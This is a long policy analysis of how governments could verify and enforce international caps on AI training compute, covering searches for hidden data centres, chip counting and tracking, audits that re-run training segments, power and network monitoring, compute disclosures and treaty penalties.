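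Combining satellite imagery with power records should help. If each missed half of all sites, and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only a quarter. A government hiding a site would presumably try to defeat both, so the real share missed would be higher.

Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion is about right for today's large sites. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Colossus 2, a site in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, with capacity equal to 1.1 million H100s on 946 MW. At that ratio, 10 MW supports nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, uses different chips, and at its ratio the figure would be about 7,900. As chips become more efficient, the 10 MW line will allow more computing.

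The discussion so far assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. A site at the top of that range could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in nine and a half months, so a hidden training run could breach even the highest proposed caps.

Koopmanschap and Barten admit that these numbers are uncertain. Their estimate of 10,000 H100s comes from Clymer's analysis alone, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. They describe the effect of concealment as under-investigated and very uncertain. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, which makes their assessment too optimistic if people can train dangerous models on that hardware. Nor do they cover legal and commercial obstacles or how the United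 States and China would check each other's enforcement, and either problem could prevent a search from starting.

### Counting the chips that exist

Searchers could also put an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster by estimating how many chips factories have made and subtracting those with known owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how its researchers make such estimates from chipmakers' earnings, company disclosures, press reports and industry analysts' work. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies. About 1.1 million of the rest belonged to Chinese customers, whom Epoch counts as one group, and almost 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

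Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's capacity at about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of around 20 million. These appear to be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. That unit is more useful here because how much computing the missing chips could do matters more for a cap than how many there are.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s working together would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. The count cannot rule out that the missing chips are all in one place, though nobody thinks they are.

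The lower the cap on training compute, the more accurate a count of chips must be. It would take 290,000 H100s to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days. To show that nobody had hidden that many, inspectors would need to account for 98.6% of a stock of 20.2 million. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take only 290, so inspectors would need to account for 99.9986% of the stock. No count based on sales estimates could be that precise, so governments would need a register of individual chips.

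Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is, either. Epoch tracks who bought the chips, but a company may install them in another country or rent them to someone else. Chipmakers also record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will use the chips. Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, although the estimates described earlier suggest there could be hundreds of thousands of them.

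The count is more useful for deciding where to search. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, while Chinese companies own just over 5%. American regulators could therefore check most of the world's stock by visiting a few companies with audited accounts. A Chinese cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would use about 9% of the country's known capacity. It would be hard to divert that much without leaving a gap in somebody's records, though a government that built its cluster from smuggled chips would leave no such gap.

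### Following new chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres. They think these may be too hard to find, while only a few companies can make the chips. As in the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

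Almost every advanced AI chip depends on the same few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates both the making of processors and the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could check these suppliers' records against one another. If memory makers had shipped enough memory for 1.1 million chips but packaging plants had declared only 1 million, inspectors would know to ask about the other 100,000.

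Tracking works less well for chips that China makes for itself. Epoch reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such factories are too large and complex. But a known factory could still under-report its output, and outsiders would need access to find out. The industry's concentration therefore helps most if China agrees to let inspectors into its factories.

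Tracking also comes too late for chips that are already missing. If tracking worked perfectly from the first day of an agreement, governments would only have to search once, for the chips hidden before that day. The hidden stock could not grow, and some of it would wear out, though better algorithms would make the rest more useful.

Somebody has to check that chips stay at their declared sites. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart also describe a remote method, in which a chip answers messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. An owner could make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem nearer. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and the reported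 location would be unreliable if somebody extracted that key. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips would need better protection against tampering before this method could be relied on.

In March 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require the Commerce Department to introduce location checks for advanced AI chips to stop smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The same technology could later help enforce a compute cap.

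### Training spread over many sites

A search for large buildings misses a training run divided among many small sites. Developers can connect such sites over the internet, although ordinary connections are much slower than the links inside a data centre. This left a gap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which required registration only for clusters with more computing speed than 16 H100s. The draft banned unregistered clusters from working together, but inspectors who found one small site might have been unable to prove that it belonged to a network.

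*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from MIRI, where Scher works, describes a change to the draft meant to close the gap. The register would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips were slower. MIRI estimates that a cheat trying to train a frontier-scale model would then need five times as many sites and pay nearly twice as much. These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to distributed runs much larger than anyone has tried.

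A government that expected a decisive lead might accept double the cost, so the need for more sites is probably the better deterrent. According to MIRI, a frontier-scale network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician would report it. A run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would need a much smaller network and fewer people, so the risk of being reported is a weaker deterrent under a low cap than under a high one.

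### Intelligence and whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project may reveal what satellites cannot detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with AI rules. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. These could start sooner than the technical methods because they need little preparation. But the paper rates the effectiveness of all three as "unclear". How well interviews work, for example, depends on whether staff can lie without getting caught.

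Intelligence agencies have long searched for secret weapons programmes, but in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects secret AI projects to be harder to find. Data centres and chips are the only inputs that take up much physical space, and research needs relatively few chips. He cites Barnett's finding that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic improvements behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. An intelligence agency might therefore find a large secret training run but miss the research that made it more efficient.

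Because few people have the right skills, agencies could also watch for experts who suddenly stop publishing or change employers. This will become less useful if AI systems take over most of the research, since agencies cannot interview a program or notice when it is moved to another location.

Scher suggests encouraging insiders to come forward by copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would offer the same share of fines to people who report chip smuggling, though it still needed House approval. A $100 million fine would earn the whistleblower between $10 million and $30 million, which could outweigh the risk of losing a career.

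That incentive disappears when the culprit is a foreign government, because the United States cannot collect a fine from a secret Chinese project. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families instead. He also suggests that national leaders publicly declare that working on a secret AI project is a serious offence, even under orders. Such a declaration is easy to make and might embolden some insiders, but a leader who had approved the project could make it too.

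Somebody also has to act on the tip quickly, because an illegal run may last only a month. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other government may not refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. Countries have accepted satellite monitoring more readily. Arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to monitor the other from a distance and forbade interference. A compute agreement could include the same terms, but satellites would be little help in finding a site that looks like a supermarket.

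### How to measure what searchers would miss

Much of this uncertainty comes from a lack of testing. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for "red teaming", in which one group tries to defeat a system another has built. To test searches for hidden data centres, a cooperating government could give searchers a region to examine without telling them how many AI sites it contained. Some operators would carry on as normal and others would try to stay hidden. Organisers would record what share of the sites of each size the searchers found, how long they took and how many ordinary buildings they mistook for AI sites.

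Such a test needs many more than four small sites. If searchers found all 29 of 29 concealed sites, the organisers could be about 95% confident that the true detection rate was above 90%, at least for sites like those in the test. Publishing the results could help cheats as well as searchers, so governments might prefer to keep details of the concealed sites secret.

Governments could learn more about how well they can find undeclared data centres at the start of an agreement, when each side declares its sites. Before seeing the other side's declaration, an intelligence agency could list the sites it already knew about. If it had found 40 of the 50 declared sites with around 1,000 H100s, it would have missed one in five. It would probably miss a larger share of undeclared sites, because the other side would be trying to hide them, so 80% would be an optimistic estimate of the share it could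 find.

If agencies could find nearly all sites with 1,000 H100s within a few months, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would be fairly safe from a single hidden site, because a site with fewer chips would need more than nine months to reach the cap. If agencies regularly missed sites with 100,000 H100s, enforcing even a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would depend on tips from insiders and on tracking chips.

Governments could also match the rules to what they can detect. Scher and colleagues mention a staged version of their treaty that would not immediately require clusters of about 100 H100s to move to central sites. It would extend to smaller clusters as intelligence agencies got better at finding them. They compare it to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. They acknowledge that staging would give states more opportunities to hide chips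 before the stricter rules took effect.

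## Checking what declared data centres compute

Inspectors who know a data centre's location must still find out what its chips are doing. They need to confirm that the declared jobs were what the operator claimed, and that the chips had no spare time for undeclared jobs. The operator will want them to do this without seeing its models, data or methods.

### Re-running part of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, set out a scheme that later proposals have drawn on. It works because a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, depend on everything that happened in training. Two developers who used different data or trained for different lengths of time would almost never end up with the same weights.

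Each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would interrupt the chip at random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average. It would copy whatever part of the model's weights the chip was holding and compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the copy. Even a slight change in the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash alone. The chip would store the hash for inspectors, while the operator kept the copy. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy was made.

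The developer would also keep a training record containing the settings, the data in the order it was used, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors would pick chips at random from an ownership register, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For every hash, the developer would have to supply a record of the training that produced the hashed weights.

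Inspectors would then test the record by re-running parts of the training. They would load a saved copy of the weights, train on the recorded data up to the point of the next saved copy, and compare their result with that copy. The two should match closely but not exactly, because small differences between machines build up. A developer that trained for 100 days and saved the weights every hour would have 2,400 of these segments, and re-running 24 of them would take about 1% of the original compute. If the record passed, inspectors could add up the operations in it and compare the total with the cap.

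A developer that had broken the cap would have to either hand over a record that proved the violation or forge one that led to the same weights. Shavit concedes that nobody has shown that forgery is hard. Other researchers found ways to fool earlier methods of this type, which were meant to let a developer prove that it owned a model. A government might also be willing to spend more on the forgery than it had spent on the training run.

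One defence is to require developers to submit hashes of their settings and data before training starts, when they cannot know what the weights will be at each snapshot. But in reinforcement learning the data comes from the model's own attempts, and Shavit did not see an obvious way to submit hashes of that data in advance. This gap has grown since 2023 because developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more.

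Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce, to stop developers from splitting one long run into several short ones. This would be awkward because developers have legitimate reasons to continue training old models. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist studied how companies that rent out computing power might detect customers who split up their work to avoid rules, and were fairly optimistic that this could be done.

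### How many checks are enough

Suppose 1% of the jobs at a site are illicit, and inspectors recognise an illicit job whenever they check one. Each random check has a 99% chance of finding none. The chance that 300 independent checks all find none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Three hundred checks work about as well on a million jobs as on ten thousand, but if only 0.1% of the jobs are illicit, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

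The checks stop being independent if inspectors make them in batches. If a site has 100 equal buildings and one of them does all the illicit work, inspectors who make 300 checks, 100 in each of three buildings, have only a 3% chance of choosing the right building.

A single trick that fools every check has a similar effect. If there is a 20% chance that the operator has found a way to forge records that always pass, no number of checks can raise the chance of detection above 80%. Inspectors therefore gain more from adding a different kind of test than from repeating the same one. Shavit suggests that they keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

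Operators must also be unable to predict which segments will be re-run. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for scientists who want to check one another's training runs, makes the trainer lock in a record first. The segments are then chosen using a random number generated after the trainer commits. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which audits fine-tuning that a customer has paid someone else to do, instead chooses segments using measurements from the run. This might find suspicious segments with fewer checks, but a cheat who knew the selection method could try to make illicit segments look ordinary.

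Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. The table applies his formula to the proposed caps and shows how many chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a year-long illegal run within 30 days of its end. The last two columns treat the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents as actual H100s.

| Cap | One operator with 100,000 H100s | Whole world | Inspectors needed worldwide |
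|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 7,600 | about 1.5 million | about 1,500 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 760 | about 150,000 | about 150 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 6 | about 1,500 | 2 |

The number of inspectors is based on Shavit's assumption that each can examine 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would need a similar number, while a cap of 10²⁴ would need more than five times as many.

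These figures are for runs that use at least twice the capped amount, because a snapshot proves a breach only if the chip took it after the run had passed the cap. The worldwide columns treat all owners as one, so they cover the case where several companies each lend a few chips to a shared illegal run. The figures also assume that inspectors can sample every chip, but Shavit would have to exempt some, since firmware cannot yet reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. Inspectors could not detect training on the exempt chips by sampling the others.

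### Accounting for the rest of the time

Re-running declared jobs can show that they were reported honestly, but an illegal run might not be declared. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that each data centre keep a register of what its chips did. Inspectors would check the register, then assess whether the chip-hours still unaccounted for were enough for a violation.

To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP at a site with 10,000 H100s, inspectors would need to account for more than 99% of a year's chip-hours. For a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 92% would be enough. Chips are always idle some of the time because they break down or wait for work. If an operator reported 7% idle time over the year and inspectors could not confirm it, the unverified chip-hours would be enough for almost 9×10²⁴ FLOP, nearly nine times the lowest proposed cap.

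### Measurements that do not rely on the operator's software

Operators control the software that reports what their chips are doing, so several researchers propose taking measurements that don't rely on it. Besides three checks that depend on people, Baker and colleagues describe security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that read physical signals such as power use.

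Power use can reveal training because the chips in a large run alternate in step between computing and exchanging results, which makes the site's power rise and fall in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated sites that claimed to be only running finished models. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tested eight disguises. Over a day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. In small experiments, that disguise required about two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

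*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same researchers, reached a much less encouraging result about how much computing a power meter could rule out. The energy used per operation varies with the data and the number format, so a small amount of work and a large amount can draw the same power. Based on tests of Nvidia A100 chips, the paper calculated that a meter alone might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work.

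Under the tightest restrictions considered, which included re-running the declared jobs, the hidden share fell to 5.9%. If that also held for 10,000 H100s running for a year, nearly 2×10²⁵ operations could go undetected. Meters are therefore much better at finding training where there should be none than at showing that a permitted run stayed under its cap. They could also help confirm that chips reported as idle were idle.

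Sensors can also be placed closer to the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings include training hidden in work declared as serving customers. Tests on this scale cannot show how well the method would work on thousands of chips run by a hostile operator.

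*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every data cable between a site's chips and the outside world. The taps would record only hashes of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data behind a hash, and the operator would have to send it to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had altered the data, its hash would not match. This check confirms what passed through the cables, but somebody has to judge separately whether the rules allowed the work.

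Slower connections between chips could prevent large training runs instead of detecting them. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. A link of one megabyte a second could still carry more than 100,000 words of text to and from users every second. But chips training a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, those updates come to about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and sending them once over that link would take over nine days. Developers can compress the updates or send them less often, so the limit on link speed would need a wide margin.

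The 128 chips could still train a model by themselves. If they were H100s, they would take about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than six years to reach 10²⁵. Slow links would therefore work well for enforcing the higher caps, but the lowest cap would need smaller groups or regular checks of what each group was doing.

On-chip reporting could provide more detail, but an operator with unlimited time alone with a chip can probably defeat its protections. Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the physical damage that tampering leaves. Scher and Thiergart favour a secure processor added next to each AI chip, in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tries to open it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

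| Method | What it can show | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | Number and identity of chips | Entry to the site | Available now |
| Power measurement | Whether training is probably under way | A trusted meter at the site or on the chip | Simulations and small experiments |
| Network taps | Whether declared data matches what passed through the cables | Every outside connection | Designs |
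| Slow links between groups of chips | That large joint runs would be impractical | Control of the cabling, but no access to code | Small changes to existing technology |
| On-chip reporting | What was in a chip's memory | Secure firmware or an added processor | Needs development |
| Secure re-running | Whether a declared job happened as described | Training records and a facility that both sides trust | Needs development |

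Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, sort the available approaches into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treat them as complementary. They do not claim that a complete system is ready. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that would require building special-purpose verification hardware and installing it in data centres.

Inspectors can begin much earlier, but they need more than access to the building. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector without tools learns almost nothing about a computer's work by standing next to it. To find out what the chips had computed, inspectors would need records, meters or permission to question staff.

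### Audited compute disclosures

Checks on American companies could start with something simpler, because US regulators can demand the companies' records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor would have to confirm both that the chips it could see did what the company claimed and that the company had no computing power outside the auditor's view.

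Dean and Larsen describe the log that the auditor would examine. Each entry gives a job's chip-hours, the type of chip, when the job ran and who ran it. Entries for research jobs also link to their code and data, and to any other jobs they started. Entries for finished models give the model's name and the number of tokens it processed. The log would not include the text of conversations that the company had promised customers not to keep.

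The company would publish the share of compute that went to each kind of work, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give this invented example of a company that has not slowed down:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Systems that watch for misuse | 4% |
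| Idle | 7% |

An outside auditor would verify these shares. Each disclosure would also explain the method, estimate the error and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those the company had not counted as capabilities research, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute used by all such projects were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If 1% were mislabelled, the chance would be 26%. Even when the sample included a mislabelled project, someone would still have to recognise from the description that the label was false.

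Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California requires large developers to publish, and later in financial reports or another place where false statements carry serious penalties. They expect this to make chief executives check their own companies more carefully, since staff could mislead them into making a false report.

They do not think the basic version could withstand a determined company, because a binding limit would give the company a strong reason to distort the figures. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even then. Their summary of this claim does not include what the 6% is a percentage of, and that matters a great deal for the 15% cap on capabilities research that they use to estimate the delay.

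If the error is six percentage points of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, an overrun of 40%. A regulator could allow for this by setting the reported limit at 9%. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%, which hardly matters. Either way, the error figure is a forecast for a system that nobody has yet run under pressure.

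An error that is tolerable for a limit on research could be far too large for a cap on training. For a company with a million H100s, 6% of a year's compute is about 7.6×10²⁶ FLOP, which is not quite enough for one run of 10²⁷ FLOP but enough for 75 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. To enforce a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, auditors would have to trace individual jobs as well as check the totals.

It is also hard for a company to prove that its log is complete. Scher describes a similar problem with the filters that AI companies already use to detect dangerous requests. A company could easily extend these filters to detect forbidden AI research, but it would find it much harder to convince outside inspectors that the filters covered every use of its models.

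### What else inspectors would learn

American companies might not like opening their records to an auditor, but they have shared laws and courts to protect them if the auditor leaks, and rival governments don't. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is why arms control is so rare. According to a summary of their view in War on the Rocks, an inspecting state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses the inspecting state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when forbidden and permitted work happen in the same building.

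An AI cluster may serve customers one day and military analysts the next. An inspector measuring a training run might also learn how many chips the country had, how they were connected, how often they failed and which sites did secret work. War on the Rocks also warns that harmless-looking reports can reveal more when combined. For example, a series of power readings could show how often a laboratory ran experiments. A government would also have to consider what a rival might learn from stored readings a few years later, with better AI.

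The United States and the Soviet Union faced this conflict in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from a natural tremor, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, while the American government wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, including how inspections would work, and settled that year for a partial ban, which left underground tests legal.

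The odds of catching a secret test help to explain why experts could not settle the number of inspections. Suppose a country had 100 suspicious tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors visited tremors at random. They would have a 14% chance of finding a test with three visits and a 31% chance with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but each government still had to decide how much doubt it could accept and how much spying it would tolerate in return. The United States and China would have to make the same judgement about compute, even if engineers could tell them exactly how much assurance each additional check would add.

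*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, uses a model to illustrate how sensitive an agreement might be to this cost. Two countries pause AI development, and the pause lasts only while each gains at least as much from it as it spends on the monitoring needed to deter cheating. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster as time passes, and deterring one takes more and more monitoring. In the main example, cooperation remains worthwhile for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement fail from the start.

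These durations follow from assumed payoffs and are not forecasts. Gan also counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe. If governments gave the loss of secrets as much weight as the expense of monitoring, including it would have the same effect as doubling that expense.

### Checking secrets without seeing them

Engineers hope to limit what inspectors learn to whether a rule was kept. In Shavit's scheme, the developer first hands over only hashes of its training records. Later it loads the full records onto a small cluster of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. An agreed program checks that the records match the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments of training and adds up the compute. Inspectors see the result, but the data and weights never leave the cluster.

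Some Chinese experts also like the general idea. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is possible in principle, but in 2023 Shavit judged the purely cryptographic methods too slow for the largest training runs. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, hardware that keeps data private during computation already works on a limited scale for less sensitive material, but protecting the most valuable secrets would take serious investment.

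The two governments would also need to trust the cluster. Each might suspect that the other had tampered with the chips before they arrived, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper of June 2026, tries to avoid the problem by re-running the jobs on fast, complicated machines that nobody has to trust. Small, simple devices, which are easier to examine for hidden features, would compute the hashes, compare the results and control what information got out. The design is meant to be quick to fit to existing data centres, but it is still only a proposal. War on the Rocks calls the ability to prove compliance without revealing other secrets still "conjecture" when the opponent is a state.

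Innocent mismatches could undo some of this protection. Suppose 1% of honest re-runs fail to match because of faulty equipment or small differences between machines. An audit of 300 segments would then produce three false alarms on average, and at least one about 95% of the time. Inspectors could accept looser matches, but a cheat could exploit the extra tolerance. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an earlier draft of the June proposal, says the two sides must agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch. Each step would require more disclosure, until they can attribute the mismatch to a technical error or to cheating. The draft cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

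An operator might refuse the next step because it was cheating or because the disputed job was a military secret. Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would. That is reasonable for a company but risky between nuclear powers, so the false alarm rate needs to be very low before an agreement depends on the system. Companies could start measuring that rate now. Shavit suggests that they publish hashes of the records from their large training runs and help one another check them. This would show how often an accurate record fails the test, though it would not rule out undisclosed runs.

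## Penalties for a breach and limits designed for weak checks

When a re-run fails to match or an operator refuses an inspection, somebody has to decide whether that proves a breach and how to respond. Within one country, regulators and courts can decide, but the United States and China have no court that both would obey, and an illegal training run may finish while they argue.

### Judging the evidence in time

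Only the European Commission enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. It must hear a company's reply before fining it, and the company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. In California, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and must persuade a court to impose it.

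In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an executive council of the United States and China judges suspected breaches. A government that suspects another must notify it. The suspected government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the council for a challenge inspection. Once the council approves one, inspectors must be let into the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

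But the council can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In a council of two, the equivalent rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both members objected.

The five days for an explanation and one for access add up to six days, plus the time the council takes to deliberate. An accuser can skip the explanation and ask for an inspection immediately, but still needs the council's agreement. A site with 10,000 H100s needs three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the run could be over before inspectors arrive. It needs 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves time to act if somebody notices early.

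A treaty could gain time by freezing the suspected chips until the dispute is settled. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping 10,000 H100s for six days would cost an innocent owner about $2.9 million. That loss is small compared with the harm from most other mistakes a judge could make. However, a freeze requires a site where inspectors already control the power.

How sure the judge should be depends on the response. Let W be the cost of acting against an innocent party, H the harm from ignoring a real breach, and q the chance that the suspect is guilty. Acting does more good than harm on average if qH is larger than (1 − q)W, which rearranges to

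q > W/(W + H)

Suppose ignoring a breach does 90 units of harm. If wrongly demanding records does 1 unit, a demand is justified once the chance of guilt passes about 1%. Bombing a data centre requires a chance of guilt above 75% if a mistaken strike does 270 units of harm.

Even a good test may leave the judge far from certain. If 100 of 10,000 sites are cheating, a test that catches 90% of cheats but also flags 5% of honest sites would flag 90 cheats and 495 honest sites, so a flagged site has only a 15% chance of being guilty. If a second, unrelated test with the same error rates also flags it, the chance rises to about 77%. By the formula, that would barely justify the air strike, even though the chance of bombing an innocent site would be almost one in four.

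Scher and colleagues would allow a government to use force on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. Rival governments could interpret "credible evidence" very differently. A government does not need the council's permission before acting, so in an emergency it would judge the evidence itself, and the council would review the action afterwards.

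### What could happen to a violator

Some of the available responses can interrupt a training run, while others only punish the developer later.

| Response | Who decides | Can it stop a run already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine | European Commission, subject to the courts | No |
| US state penalty | Attorney general and courts | No |
| Loss of chip supply | Governments and chip suppliers | Only if the run needs more chips |
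| Draft treaty's measures | Executive council, or one government acting alone | Yes, if they act in time |
| Sabotage by a rival | The rival government | Yes, if it can find the run |

The largest EU fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU doesn't cap training compute, so the fine is for breaking the AI Act's reporting and safety duties. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. But a start-up with €10 billion from investors and no sales could be fined at most €15 million, although it might be just as able to train a dangerous model. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which might cost it more than the fine, but neither penalty would deter a government running a secret project.

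American state penalties are much smaller. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York's law will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million in computing alone, so a $1 million fine would add less than 1%. These laws punish missing reports and false statements, so they are more useful for getting developers to report honestly than for limiting the size of training runs.

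Losing access to new chips could hurt a developer much more, and the threat also works across borders. But it deters only developers who would keep their access by complying. China already cannot buy Nvidia's best products. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could get under licence. He added that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while they built up their own industry. The United States had tightened its restrictions again days earlier. It would have to offer China more chips for complying with a cap before it could threaten to cut off supply as a penalty.

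China could also retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures to the November restrictions. China had suspended, but not abolished, a ban on exporting minerals such as gallium and germanium to the United States. A developer that loses its suppliers also still has the chips it already owns.

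Under the draft treaty, the council could respond to a violation with closer monitoring, an order to give up hardware, or a call for sanctions. If these failed, governments could launch cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Except in emergencies, they would have to try milder steps first, such as visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A government using force would publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the violation as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

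Scher and colleagues argue that stating this explicitly makes the threat clearer and its misuse less likely. The precedents they cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Unlike those targets, China has nuclear weapons, and a promise not to retaliate would be hard to rely on after American missiles had hit a Chinese data centre.

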